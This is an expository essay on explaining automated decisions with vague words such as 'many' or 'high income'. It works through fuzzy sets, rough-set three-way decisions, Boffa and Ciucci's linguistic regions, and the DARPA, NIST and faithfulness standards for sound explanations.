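# Explaining automated decisions in natural language: do words make decision models transparent?

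## The claim and the ideas behind it

An automated decision model is a procedure, usually a computer program, that takes in facts about a case and returns a decision about it. Banks use such models to grant or refuse loans, and hospitals use them to pick out patients who need a closer look. Many of these models work on numbers in ways that the people affected cannot follow. Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of research that tries to make these decisions intelligible to people. A recurring proposal in the field is to explain decisions in ordinary words. For example, someone might be told that "many" of her payments came late, or that her income is "very high", where the model uses a proportion or a threshold.

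The claim behind the proposal is roughly that people without technical training can better understand and check a model's decisions if someone describes in ordinary words which cases it accepts and which it rejects. In *Three-way decisions with evaluative linguistic expressions*, Boffa and Ciucci (2024) sort cases with the help of phrases such as "extremely big" and write that non-technical users "can better understand the reliability of the procedures related to the final decisions". They introduce the point with "of course", but their paper is mathematical, used no data, and did not test the explanations on readers. The claim is also stronger than it looks, because understanding the reliability of a procedure means knowing when to trust it, which requires more of a reader than following why one applicant got a loan.

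Wilbik (2023) makes much the same case in *Towards Explainable Linguistic Summaries*, calling language the natural way for humans to communicate and citing experiments in which some people made better decisions from text than from numbers or figures. Mariotti, Alonso and Gatt (2020), in *Towards Harnessing Natural Language Generation to Explain Black-box Models*, add that people have trouble reasoning about probabilities, especially in numerical form. But they conclude more cautiously that language could "potentially" let an end-user understand a model without a detailed background in mathematics.

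### A decision region in three forms

Suppose a bank looks only at an applicant's monthly income in euros, *m*, and the percentage of that income that already goes on repaying debts, *d*. The bank accepts anyone who earns at least 3,000 and spends at most 30 per cent of their income on repayments. It rejects anyone who earns 2,000 or less or spends 50 per cent or more on repayments. It refers everyone else to a loan officer.

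Every possible applicant can be plotted as a point on a graph with income along the bottom and repayments up the side. The bank's policy divides the graph into three pieces. Each piece is a *decision region*, the set of all cases to which the model gives the same decision. A scheme with an undecided piece, like this one, is a *three-way decision*, and specialists call its pieces the positive, negative and boundary regions.

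The accept region can take at least three forms:

- a formula: A = {(*m*, *d*) : *m* ≥ 3000 and *d* ≤ 30}
- an if-then rule: IF income is at least 3,000 AND repayments are at most 30 per cent, THEN accept
- a sentence: "The bank accepts people with a high income and low debts."

The rule carries the same information as the formula and is easier to read without the braces. The sentence leaves out the numbers. An applicant who earns 2,900 and owes nothing might read it and expect a loan, since 2,900 is a high income in many towns, but the bank will send her to the loan officer. "Low debts" is also ambiguous. The bank counts a mortgage of 200,000 euros as low debt as long as the repayments stay under 30 per cent of income, but the borrower probably would not.

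The sentence replaces symbols with prose and exact numbers with vague words. A bank could make the first change without the second ("we accept people who earn at least 3,000 euros and..."). A *verbal explanation* is any account of a decision or a decision region in natural-language sentences. If readers do well or badly with one, it takes some care to work out which of the two changes caused the result.

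### Fuzzy sets and truth degrees

The usual way to give a vague word an exact meaning is to use a *fuzzy set*. Zadeh (1965), in *Fuzzy Sets*, defined this as a class of objects with "a continuum of grades of membership", in which every object gets a grade between 0 and 1. An ordinary set has only members and non-members. In a later commentary on that paper, Zadeh informally described a fuzzy set as "a class with unsharp boundaries".

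For the bank, let "high income" have grade 0 up to 2,000 euros and grade 1 from 4,000 euros, with a straight line in between, so that H(*m*) = (*m* − 2000) / 2000. Let "low debts" have grade 1 up to 10 per cent and grade 0 from 50 per cent, again with a straight line in between, so that L(*d*) = (50 − *d*) / 40. An applicant who earns 3,500 euros and spends 26 per cent of it on repayments then has a grade of 1500 / 2000 = 0.75 for high income and 24 / 40 = 0.6 for low debts.

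These grades also serve as *truth degrees*, numbers from 0 to 1 that measure how far a vague statement is true. "Her income is high" is true to degree 0.75. A common convention gives two statements joined by "and" the smaller of their degrees, so if "her debts are low" is true to degree 0.6, then "her income is high and her debts are low" is also true to degree 0.6. Truth degrees differ from probabilities because her income is known, and the 0.75 measures only how well the word "high" describes it.

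The bank can now base its whole policy on that one statement. It accepts an applicant when the statement holds to degree 0.5 or more, rejects when the degree is 0, and refers everyone in between to the loan officer. The applicant above, at 0.6, gets her loan. Another applicant, who earns 2,400 and spends 10 per cent on repayments, has grades of 0.2 and 1, so the statement holds to degree 0.2 and his file goes to the loan officer. These are exactly the three regions from before, because H reaches 0.5 at an income of 3,000, L falls to 0.5 at repayments of 30 per cent, and one of the two is zero exactly where the old policy rejected applicants.

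So vague words can describe a decision region without any loss, provided that the reader has the curves that define them. (The example is a favorable case, since its curves have exactly the shape needed to recover the old thresholds.) An applicant who gets a letter from the bank does not have the curves. A second bank could start "high income" at 5,000 euros, accept far fewer people, and send out the same sentence.

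### What the text is attached to, and how much it covers

In the loan example, the sentence restates a rule, and the rule is the model. Some real systems work like this. Alonso and Mencar's *Building Cognitive Cities with Explainable Artificial Intelligent Systems* describes one that advises European households on their energy use. Its rules are written in words from the start. For example, if the average consumption of a household's group is high, and the household's own hourly consumption is high, then its consumption is similar to that of others in the group. The program runs the rules, picks the results that matter for the household and inserts them into sentence templates. Although its designers are committed to verbal explanation, they combined text with graphs in the finished report because they thought the mixture would be easiest to interpret.

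Often, however, the model is a neural network or a large collection of decision trees and contains nothing that a person could read out, so someone has to add the text afterwards. Mariotti and colleagues call such models black boxes, in contrast to white boxes like a short list of rules or a single decision tree, whose workings a person can inspect. A separate process produces the added explanation by looking at the model's inputs and outputs, and they warn that the explanation "might not actually represent the real computation happening". ExpliClas, a web service they describe, can fit a simpler model to imitate the black box and then describe the simpler model in sentences. How much this description tells users about the original model depends on how good the imitation is.

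Mariotti and colleagues class fuzzy systems as grey boxes, open to inspection but harder to explain clearly, because soft thresholds differ from the categories that people find intuitive. This is slightly awkward for the claim, since fuzzy systems are the most natural source of explanations in vague words. Alonso co-wrote both papers, so this is probably best read as a caveat from within the field rather than an attack on it.

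Explanations also differ in how much of the model they cover, and many cover only a single decision. A *feature attribution*, which LIME and SHAP both produce, gives each input a number for its influence on one decision. A *counterfactual explanation* describes what would have had to be different for the decision to change. For the applicant with 2,400 euros a month, an attribution would show that his income counted against him and his small repayments counted in his favour. A counterfactual explanation would show that he would have got the loan with 3,000 euros a month.

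Both can be put into plain sentences, as they are in a conversation that Mariotti and colleagues imagine. A rejected loan applicant asks why, and the system replies that it predicts an 80 per cent chance of default. The average is 60 per cent, but her unemployment and her savings or income of under $50,000 (the dialogue does not specify which) raise the risk. The system adds that with a job and another account, her risk would fall to 30 per cent and she would get the loan. Most banks explain much less than this. Still, she can infer only that the bank rejects applicants at 80 per cent and accepts them at 30 per cent. She cannot tell where the cut-off lies, or even whether an average customer would get a loan.

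A description of the whole accept region would settle that, and it matters most for the "check" half of the claim. Suppose the bank also rejected everyone from one postcode. An applicant from there who earns 1,800 euros could receive a true letter about her low income and never learn about the postcode rule. A description of the whole region would have to mention it. A rule with two inputs fits into one sentence, but a model with two hundred inputs may have regions too complex to describe in a text of reasonable length, so the writer has to leave things out.

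### Where the idea came from

People wanted readable decisions before the phrase "explainable AI" existed. MYCIN, a research program of the early 1970s that diagnosed blood infections, could report which of its hand-written rules had led to a diagnosis. Machine learning made this harder, because a program that learns from examples may produce rules that no person would have written. Michalski (1983), in *A Theory and Methodology of Inductive Learning*, responded with a demand now known as the comprehensibility postulate. In the passage that Alonso and Mencar quote, he says that the descriptions a computer learns should be "semantically and structurally similar to those a human expert might produce" from the same cases, and that their parts should be "directly interpretable in natural language".

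Michalski's postulate required descriptions to be comprehensible to a human expert. A description can meet that standard and still baffle a loan applicant, so the postulate supports the present claim less than its frequent citation might suggest. It was also hard to put into practice. According to *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018), Donald Michie judged learning programs in the 1980s on two separate scales, how accurately they predict and how comprehensible their results are. Accuracy was easy to measure but comprehensibility was not, and the definitions of the 1990s reflect this difference.

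The vocabulary of vague words came from Zadeh. *Outline of a New Approach to the Analysis of Complex Systems* (1973) introduced the *linguistic variable*, which takes words or sentences as values instead of numbers. Height is a linguistic variable if its values are "tall", "not tall" and "very tall". Fuzzy if-then statements connect such variables. Zadeh wanted tools for systems too complicated or ill-defined for conventional analysis, and his stated reasons had little to do with explaining things to the public. In another text, he described linguistic variables and fuzzy rules as a kind of data compression, which works because many tasks tolerate imprecision. By the 1990s this work had grown into *computing with words*, a programme that represents each vague term as a fuzzy set, draws inferences from statements in everyday language and returns the results in words.

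Alonso and Mencar, who work in this tradition, hold that fuzzy sets are necessary but not sufficient for a system people can understand. The meaning the system assigns to a word must also be close to the meaning its reader gives it, so a system can use words and still not be understandable. They adapt this condition, called *cointension*, from Zadeh. They also concede that studies of the interpretability of fuzzy systems had rested mostly on "common-sense arguments and heuristic approaches".

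Interest in explanation then revived with some urgency, because neural networks performed very well but offered no explanation of their outputs. In 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched a programme on explainable AI, complaining that current systems were less useful because they could not explain their decisions. Researchers on fuzzy systems already had models with readable rules, and *Explainable Fuzzy Systems* (Alonso Moral, Castiello, Magdalena and colleagues, 2021) sets out how to generate written explanations from such models automatically. Boffa and Ciucci cite this book when they place their own work within explainable AI.

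### Four questions

"Better understand and check" covers several things that don't always occur together. Evidence for one is easy to mistake for evidence for another, so it helps to ask about each separately.

1. *Does the text match the model?* If the letter mentions income and debts while the program also looks at postcodes, clear writing will only make the applicant more confident in a false picture. A computer can test a good part of this without any readers.
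2. *Do readers take the words as intended?* The bank's "high income" starts to apply just above 2,000 euros. A surgeon's might start at 8,000, and the sentence will then mislead her even though it matches the model perfectly.
3. *Do people understand the decision better?* One way to find out is to show them a new applicant and ask what the bank will do, and then to compare their answers with those of people who saw a table, a chart or no explanation at all. Asking them whether they *feel* they understand is a different test.
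4. *Do they catch more errors?* Imagine that a fault in the program makes it accept someone who earns 1,500 euros, and attach the usual sentence about a high income and low debts. The loan officer may know the policy by heart and still wave the case through, perhaps because the sentence reads so reasonably.

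## Formal theory: defining decision regions with words such as "many"

In the loan example, the bank's thresholds came first, and the curves for "high income" and "low debts" were fitted to them. Boffa and Ciucci instead start from a phrase, turn it into a function, and use the function to sort the cases. Because the phrase is part of the model's definition, a description built this way automatically matches the model, as long as the reader is given all of it. Their paper is therefore useful for examining what words add to a decision scheme when the description's accuracy is not in doubt.

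### Groups of cases that look alike

The model belongs to rough set theory, which the Polish computer scientist Zdzisław Pawlak introduced in 1982 for data too coarse to tell every case apart. Fujita and Smarandache (2026), in *Handbook of Rough Set Extensions and Uncertainty Models*, illustrate it with six patients whose only recorded symptoms are fever and cough. Two patients have both symptoms, and one has flu while the other has a cold. Two have a high fever but no cough, and both have flu. The last two have neither symptom and are healthy.

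Any rule that uses only fever and cough has to treat the two patients with both symptoms alike. Pawlak's theory therefore sorts groups rather than individuals. Everyone with a fever and no cough has flu, so a new patient like them goes into the "definitely flu" pile. Nobody in the healthy group has flu. The group with both symptoms contains one flu case and one cold, so its members go into the boundary region as possible flu cases.

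In the usual notation, *U* is the set of all cases, *X* is the set of cases with the property of interest (here, flu), and [*x*] is the set of cases that look the same as *x*, including *x* itself. A case *x* definitely belongs to *X* if every member of [*x*] does, and possibly belongs if at least one does.

The word "all" makes this definition very strict. In a group of a thousand flu patients, one wrong diagnosis is enough to push the other 999 into the boundary. *Choquet-Based Fuzzy Rough Sets* (Theerens, Lenz and Cornelis, 2022) discusses this sensitivity to outliers in the fuzzy version of the theory, and shows that one family of more tolerant definitions amounts to replacing "all" with a vague word such as "most". Vague quantifiers were therefore already used in this field to handle noisy data, independently of any wish to explain decisions to the public.

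### Two thresholds

A more common repair uses probabilities. For each case, take the share of its group that has the property:

*p*(*x*) = |[*x*] ∩ *X*| / |[*x*]|

The bars count members. The group always contains at least *x*, so the denominator is never zero. The method then uses two thresholds, α and β, with β smaller than α. It accepts *x* if the share is at least α, rejects it if the share is at most β, and otherwise leaves it undecided. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives Pawlak's original scheme. The share also measures confidence. If 90 per cent of a group has the property, then accepting the whole group is right for nine members in ten.

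Yiyu Yao, the computer scientist who developed three-way decisions out of rough sets, derived the thresholds from the losses that mistakes cause. *Sequential three-way group decision-making for double hierarchy hesitant fuzzy linguistic term set* (2024), a recent example of the method, assigns a loss to each decision (accept, reject or wait), both for when the case has the property and for when it doesn't, and picks the decision with the lowest expected loss.

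A made-up example shows how this produces two thresholds. A publisher is deciding which groups of users should get sports news. An unwanted message costs 5, a fan missing the news costs 5, and putting off the decision costs 1 per person. If a share *p* of a group likes sport, the average cost per member is 5(1 − *p*) for sending the news, 5*p* for not sending it, and 1 for waiting. Sending costs no more than waiting when *p* is at least 0.8, and not sending costs no more than waiting when *p* is at most 0.2. So α is 0.8 and β is 0.2, and anyone who disagrees with these thresholds can dispute the costs used to calculate them.

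### From adjectives to functions

Boffa and Ciucci keep the groups, the shares and the two thresholds, but they convert each share into the truth degree of a phrase before comparing it with the thresholds.

The phrases come from the Czech mathematician Vilém Novák's theory of evaluative linguistic expressions, or *evaluative expressions* for short. The simplest ones consist of an adjective with an optional adverb in front, such as "small", "very big" or "roughly medium". The adjectives typically come in threes, with two opposites and a middle term ("weak, medium-strong, strong"). Speakers can build longer expressions with "not", "and" and "or".

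What counts as big depends on what people are talking about, and the theory handles this with three concepts:

- The *context* consists of three numbers, a typical small, medium and big value. For flats, the paper suggests 40, 70 and 100 square metres if one person is going to live there, and 70, 120 and 160 for a family of five.
- The *extension* of an expression is the function that gives its truth degrees within one context. A flat of 70 square metres is typically small for five people but medium for one, so "small" has a different extension in each context.
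- The *intension* is the rule that assigns an extension to every context. The theory treats this rule as the meaning of the expression, which explains how someone can use the same word "big" for cats and for elephants.

For shares of a group, the paper fixes one standard context, in which 0 is typically small, 0.5 is medium and 1 is big. An evaluative expression then becomes a function from the interval [0, 1] to itself. Following Novák's theory of quantifiers, the paper treats "many" as "not small", "most" as "very big", and "almost all" as "extremely big". These are the formulas for the first two, where *p* is the share:

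| | "many" (not small) | "most" (very big) |
|---|---|---|
| Truth degree 0 | *p* up to 0.0745 | *p* up to 0.83 |
| Lower part of the rise | (*p* − 0.0745)² / 0.01714, for *p* up to 0.16 | (*p* − 0.83)² / 0.00828, for *p* up to 0.895 |
| Upper part of the rise | 1 − (0.275 − *p*)² / 0.02305, for *p* up to 0.275 | 1 − (0.9575 − *p*)² / 0.00796, for *p* up to 0.9575 |
| Truth degree 1 | *p* from 0.275 | *p* from 0.9575 |

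Both curves stay at 0, rise in an S-shape over a fairly short interval, and then stay at 1. The constants come from a 2016 textbook by Novák and two colleagues. According to Boffa and Ciucci, each adverb has three experimentally estimated parameters.

Write *Ev* for the function that belongs to the chosen expression. The three *linguistic regions* are then:

- positive (accept): all *x* with *Ev*(*p*(*x*)) ≥ α
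- negative (reject): all *x* with *Ev*(*p*(*x*)) ≤ β
- boundary (undecided): all *x* with β < *Ev*(*p*(*x*)) < α

The thresholds now apply to truth degrees instead of shares. This change is easy to miss because the symbols are the same and the values often look the same.

### Six communities and the sports news

In the paper's worked example, the task is to decide which of 32 users should receive sports news. The users belong to six online communities, five with five members each and one with seven, and members of the same community count as indistinguishable. *X* is the set of the 11 users who are interested in sport. The chosen word is "many", with α = 0.8 and β = 0.2.

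| Community | Sports fans | Share | Truth degree of "many" | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 5 | 0 | 0 | reject |
| 6 | 1 of 7 | 0.14 | 0.25 | undecided |
| 2 | 1 of 5 | 0.2 | 0.75 | undecided |
| 3 | 2 of 5 | 0.4 | 1 | accept |
| 4 | 3 of 5 | 0.6 | 1 | accept |
| 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.8 | 1 | accept |

Community 2 has a share of 0.2, which falls in the upper part of the rise, so its truth degree is 1 − (0.275 − 0.2)² / 0.02305, or about 0.756, which the paper gives as 0.75. This is just below the 0.8 needed for acceptance. The paper suggests looking at the two undecided communities again later, when interests may have changed or new members may have joined.

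The verbal explanation is that sports news goes to communities in which many users are interested in sport. The paper doesn't state the numerical rule, but it follows from the formula. "Many" reaches a truth degree of 0.8 at a share *p* of about 0.207, where (0.275 − *p*)² equals 0.2 × 0.02305, and a truth degree of 0.2 at a share of about 0.133. So the scheme accepts a community if at least about 21 per cent of its members are sports fans, rejects it if at most about 13 per cent are, and waits in between. If one of the four members of community 2 who don't care for sport left, its share would rise to 25 per cent and it would get the news. If one more such person joined community 6, its share would fall to 12.5 per cent and the scheme would reject it.

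These cut-offs are far from 0.8 and 0.2. Thresholds of 0.8 and 0.2 on the shares themselves suit a publisher for whom either mistake is five times as bad as waiting. Under the same simple cost model as before, those thresholds on the truth degrees of "many" suit a publisher for whom an unwanted message is only about 1.3 times as bad as waiting, and a missed fan about 7.5 times as bad. Some publishers may well see the mistakes this way, since an unwanted sports story is a small nuisance, but using the word "many" introduced these ratios without anyone in the example choosing them.

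### The same communities with "most"

If "most" replaces "many" and the communities and thresholds stay the same, the scheme rejects all six communities. "Most" has a truth degree of 0 for shares up to 83 per cent, so Community 5, where four out of five members (80 per cent) like sport, gets a truth degree of 0.

Different thresholds would not help community 5, because α has to be greater than 0. The choice of word generally matters much more here than the choice of thresholds. Whatever the value of α, the share needed for acceptance is between 7 and 28 per cent under "many" and between 83 and 96 per cent under "most".

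The next table gives the cut-offs for several versions, calculated from the published formulas with α = 0.8 and β = 0.2. The last row uses a different curve for "most", which Theerens and colleagues offer as an example.

| Word | Wholly false up to | Wholly true from | Reject up to | Accept from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "many" | 7.5% | 27.5% | 13.3% | 20.7% |
| "most" | 83% | 95.8% | 87.1% | 91.8% |
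| "almost all" | 88.5% | 99.5% | 92.3% | 96.4% |
| "most" (Theerens and colleagues) | 30% | 90% | 49.0% | 71.0% |

In the first three rows, any community that the scheme accepts under "almost all" is also accepted under "most" and "many", as an English speaker would expect. The gap between "many" and "most" fits ordinary speech less well. If 60 per cent of a community are sports fans, the scheme treats "many members like sport" as completely true and "most members like sport" as completely false. Plenty of people would presumably say that most members of community 5 like sport and think the scheme was wrong to reject it, though experiments would be needed to establish how people really use these words.

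With the curve from Theerens and colleagues, "most" is true of community 5 to a degree of about 0.94, so the scheme accepts it. Community 4 gets 0.5 and stays undecided, and the scheme rejects the other four. So two groups of rough-set researchers can apply the same word and thresholds to the same data and disagree about two of the six communities. Neither group is wrong, because each has stipulated what "most" means, much as two banks can draw different curves for "high income".

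When the property itself is vague, two methods can disagree even if they use the same curve. Theerens and colleagues consider four basketball players who are tall to the degrees 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1, and ask how true it is that most of them are tall. Zadeh's method applies the curve to the average tallness and gives 0.875. Ronald Yager's method weights the players by rank and gives about 0.61. With α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, Zadeh's method leads to acceptance, while Yager's leaves the matter undecided. Boffa and Ciucci avoid this problem by treating interest in sport as a yes-or-no property.

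### The numbers behind the words

The central result of the paper, Theorem 1, connects the linguistic regions with the ordinary probabilistic ones. It assumes that the function *Ev* is increasing, meaning that the truth degree never falls as the share grows, and that each of the three regions contains at least one case. Then the probabilistic model with thresholds α′ and β′ produces exactly the same three regions if and only if both of these conditions hold:

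- highest undecided share < α′ ≤ lowest accepted share
- highest rejected share ≤ β′ < lowest undecided share

In the sports example with "many", the highest undecided share is 0.2 (community 2) and the lowest accepted share is 0.4 (community 3), so α′ can be anything above 0.2 and up to 0.4. The highest rejected share is 0 and the lowest undecided share is 0.14, so β′ can be anything from 0 to just below 0.14. The paper checks α′ = 0.3 and β′ = 0.1. When these thresholds are applied directly to the shares, without any words, the model again accepts communities 3, 4 and 5, rejects community 1, and leaves 2 and 6 undecided.

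The proof is mostly routine. Since *Ev* is increasing, a group with a higher truth degree can't have a lower share. So when the groups are ordered from the lowest share to the highest, the rejected ones come first, then the undecided ones, then the accepted ones. A threshold anywhere in the gap between two neighbouring regions separates them. Conversely, a threshold outside its gap always puts some group in the wrong region. In the example, an α′ of 0.2 or less would wrongly include community 2, and an α′ above 0.4 would wrongly exclude community 3. The argument for β′ is the same.

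Theorems 2 to 4 cover the cases in which one region is empty. Boffa and Ciucci leave out the case in which a single region contains everything, which they regard as not significant. The "most" version of their example is such a case, because it rejects all six communities. The equivalence still holds there, since thresholds of 0.9 and 0.8 on the plain shares also reject all six.

The theorem gives intervals rather than exact values because it is based on the groups at hand. The cut-offs in the table above come from the curves, so they reproduce the linguistic regions for any collection of groups. For example, "communities in which many members like sport, to a degree of at least 0.8" and "communities in which at least 20.7 per cent of members like sport" describe the same set, however membership changes.

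So the words relabel a partition that numbers could also produce, without making the decisions better or worse. The paper largely acknowledges this by presenting the model as a linguistic interpretation of regions "already determined with probabilistic rough sets". Any gain in transparency must therefore come from the explanation's effect on its readers, which the mathematics does not model.

There is even some reason to doubt the paper's promise that the words help non-technical users judge the procedure's reliability. In the probabilistic model, the share measures reliability. Communities 3, 4 and 5 have shares of 40, 60 and 80 per cent, yet "many" is true of all three to degree 1. When the news goes out to community 3, three of its five members have no interest in it. A reader could see this from the percentage, but if she learns only that "many" is true to degree 1, she can't, and may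 well think the decision is very safe.

Another of the paper's examples shows how much a sentence can leave for the reader to guess. Buenos Aires wants to add morning buses to the university, and an area gets them if the number of its students who take the bus between 7 and 8 is "extremely big" to a degree of at least 0.6. It gets none if the degree is 0.3 or less. In the model, this "number" is a share of the students who live in the area. Under the formula for "extremely big", at least about 95 per cent of them must take the bus at that hour for the area to qualify. An area where 900 of 1,000 students take the bus would therefore get no extra buses, while an area with ten students who all take it would get them. Few readers would guess this from the sentence, and a transport planner would probably object to it.

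People also make mistakes when they put formulas into words. In a remark after Theorem 1, Boffa and Ciucci restate their regions in words and swap two of them, so that the accepted cases are those with a probability below the lower cut-off. This is clearly a slip, because the definition and the theorem are right, and it doesn't affect the mathematics. But if the inventors of a model can mix up its regions in a verbal summary, other people who write such summaries will need to check them against the formulas.

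### Comparing methods by their words

The paper has an answer to the complaint that the words are only labels. Suppose one method for setting thresholds recommends 0.7 and 0.2, and another recommends 0.9 and 0.2. They agree about most communities, but the first accepts one that the second leaves undecided. To choose between the methods, a user needs some sense of how 0.7 differs from 0.9. Boffa and Ciucci propose to keep a single pair of truth thresholds, 0.5 and 0.3, and to express the difference between the methods through the word. The first method then selects communities in which *many* users like sport, and the second selects communities in which *almost all* do. The user picks the description that fits her purpose.

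This would be a real use for words, even though they add nothing to the partition. An editor who wants to reach only communities where practically everyone follows sport might well recognise "almost all" as her goal more easily than 0.9.

The paper assumes, for illustration, that each method's accept region equals the corresponding linguistic one, but its own formulas give the two regions different thresholds. "Many" reaches a truth degree of 0.5 at a share of about 17 per cent, while the first method accepts a community only from 70 per cent. These regions coincide only if no community has a share between those values. If half the members of a community like sport, for example, the first method leaves it undecided, although "many" is true of it to degree 1. "Almost all" is a closer match, since it reaches 0.5 at about 94 per cent and the second method accepts from 90. Because the match depends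 on which communities exist, a correct label can become false when a new community joins.

Boffa and Ciucci also remark that it is easy to go the other way, from given probability thresholds to truth thresholds, for any increasing expression. That seems too optimistic. For three groups with shares of 10, 50 and 80 per cent, probability thresholds of 0.7 and 0.2 reject the first, leave the second undecided and accept the third. But "most" has a truth degree of 0 for all three, so no truth thresholds can separate them. Words can describe a numerical partition only if there is a word whose curve rises in the right places, and none of the curves for "many", "most" and "almost all" rises between 28 and 83 per cent.

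The paper compares words such as "many" with bare thresholds such as (0.7, 0.2), which few lay readers would welcome. But a threshold can also be written as an ordinary sentence, such as "at least 70 per cent of the members like sport". The editor might find that just as clear as "many", and it would still be true after the next community joined.

### What the theory leaves open

Theorem 1 covers only increasing expressions. The truth degree of "small" falls as the share grows, and that of "medium" rises and then falls. The authors put extending the results to such words first on their list of future work. The restriction affects one of their examples, since they recommend "extremely small" for a city that wants to cut bus services. "Small" looks easy to handle, because a small share of sports fans is a large share of people who aren't fans, and the function increases if one counts those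 people instead. A scheme based on "medium" is harder, because it would accept groups in the middle of the scale and reject groups at both ends, which no single pair of thresholds on the share can do. More numbers could do it, for example "accept between 40 and 60 per cent", so even here the words would not describe anything that numbers can't.

The paper explicitly treats the thresholds α and β as arbitrary values rather than deriving them from equations, as Yao does. This is reasonable in a general theory, but in a letter to a rejected applicant, someone would have to justify the threshold of 0.8, and it is hard to say what would make 0.8 the right truth degree for "many".

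*Ternary Decision Trees with Locally-Adaptive Uncertainty Zones* (Smits, 2026) ties the undecided region directly to costs. The method flags a case as uncertain when the chance of an error times the cost of an error exceeds the cost of flagging. If an error costs ten times as much as a flag, the method flags every case with a chance of error above 10 per cent. In practice the chance of error has to be estimated, and the paper tries five ways of doing so. On mammography data, one version flagged 10.8 per cent of the cases and gained 0.71 per cent in accuracy on the rest. A patient or a doctor can argue with such a rule because it depends on how bad they think an error would be.

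The explanations still need truth degrees, too. The full explanation for community 3 is that many of its users are interested in sport with a truth degree of at least 0.8. This replaces a percentage with a number on a scale the reader has probably never seen. Leaving the number out makes the explanation less accurate, since "many" is true of community 2 to a degree of 0.75 and the scheme does not accept community 2. For any number *t*, the theory also includes an expression that is true to degree 1 when the share is at least *t* and to degree 0 otherwise. A scheme based on such an expression leaves nothing undecided and needs no truth degrees in its explanations, but the expression means "at least *t*", so the explanations have to give the exact number again.

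The claim about non-technical users was untested when the paper came out, and later work has gone in other directions. In *Hexagons of Opposition in Linguistic Three-Way Decisions*, Boffa and Ciucci (2023) arrange regions based on different expressions in diagrams that show their logical relations. Murinová, Fiala and colleagues, including Boffa and Novák, continue the logical work in *Graded hexagon of opposition in fuzzy natural logic with new intermediate quantifiers* (2025). An undated paper by Murinová and Fiala comes closer to explanation, but it uses the same kinds of expression to describe scientific data rather than decisions.

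Other researchers on three-way decisions also use linguistic terms, but often for a different purpose. In *Fuzzy Information Evolution with Three-Way Decision in Social Network Group Decision-Making* (2025), for example, the terms express the opinions of the participants in a group decision. There seems to be no published study in which readers saw Boffa and Ciucci's linguistic regions next to the equivalent percentages and had to say what the model would do.

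## Conceptual and legal standards: what counts as a sound explanation

A proof can show that a phrase and a pair of percentages pick out the same cases, but whether the phrase is a good explanation depends on what people need explanations for. Researchers, standards bodies and courts have all tried to define those needs. The sentence from the loan example, "The bank accepts people with a high income and low debts", does well by some of their standards and badly by others.

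### What explainable AI was meant to achieve

DARPA announced its programme on explainable AI in 2016, and the research ran from 2017 to 2021, according to Gunning, Vorm and colleagues in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*. In an earlier account, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, two of its managers, Gunning and Aha (2019), describe the goal as systems that can explain their rationale to a user, characterise their strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in future. They had in mind a user who has to act on a system's output, such as an intelligence analyst with a list of recommendations to follow up. In the loan example, that user is the loan officer rather than the applicant.

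A user of such a system should be able to find out why it did something, why it didn't do something else, when it succeeds and fails, when to trust it, and how to correct an error. The loan sentence helps explain why the system made its decision and gives a rough idea of what the bank will do next. But it contains nothing about success or failure, so a loan officer can't learn from it how many people with high incomes and low debts repay their loans.

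Gunning and Aha also insist that nobody can measure an explanation's effectiveness automatically, because it depends on how much the explanation helps people. They propose experiments on users' satisfaction, their mental model of the system (their own picture of how it works), their performance at a task, and whether they trust the system when they should. The programme's framework lists whether users can identify and correct errors as "extra credit". But the claim that ordinary words let people both understand and check decisions can't be established without that measure, because it tests whether people can check them.

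The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set out a more general standard. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, propose these principles for any system that is supposed to be explainable:

- *Explanation*: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- *Meaningful*: the intended recipients understand the explanation.
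- *Explanation accuracy*: the explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output, or the system's process.
- *Knowledge limits*: the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The explanation principle is deliberately weak, so even a false and unreadable explanation would satisfy it. Explanation accuracy is separate from the accuracy of the decisions, since a bank can accurately describe a foolish lending policy.

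The principle of knowledge limits is connected to three-way decisions, since the model makes no decision in the undecided region. But Phillips and colleagues distinguish low confidence from a case outside the system's domain, such as a photo of an apple given to a program that classifies birds. The bank's policy has no way to detect such cases. If an applicant entered her monthly salary as 25,000 because she is paid in Swedish kronor, the program would treat her as very rich and accept her, with the usual sentence about a high income.

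Phillips and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy and meaningfulness can conflict. Their example is the American weather alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!", which gives no reason for the warning and so might score badly on accuracy, but is about the right length for someone who must take shelter quickly. A refused loan applicant has more time to read. The principles allow for such differences, but they don't specify how much accuracy a lender may give up to make a letter clearer.

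### Faithful or merely convincing

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two properties that researchers in natural language processing had often treated as one. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's "true reasoning process". *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation is to people. They illustrate the difference with a program that learns to write explanations by imitating human-written ones. Its output may read well, but nothing ensures that it reflects the model it is supposed to explain.

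The loan sentence is faithful if the reader has the bank's definitions of "high" and "low". It is also plausible, because people expect banks to care about income and debts, but it would be just as plausible from a bank that decided by postcode. Jacovi and Goldberg think that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and mistakes that explanation for the model's real reasoning.

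They conclude that human judgement should play no part in evaluating faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. They also don't accept better decisions by users as evidence of faithfulness. Suppose a program highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions that came with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, although the highlighting had nothing to do with how the model worked.

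It is hard to say whether an explanation must be faithful only to a model's decisions or also to how the model reaches them. The bank could apply its policy with thresholds in euros or with the curves for "high income" and "low debts", and the decisions would be identical. Jacovi and Goldberg find that researchers often assume that two models reason in the same way if and only if they make the same predictions. This assumption is harmless when an explanation only describes a decision region, since a region is just a set of cases, but it is less harmless when the explanation uses the word "because". Suppose a bank's program uses the average income of an applicant's street instead of her own income, in a town where both lead to the same decisions. "We refused you because your income is low" would then match every decision but misstate the reason, and the error would surface when someone rich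 moved into a poor street.

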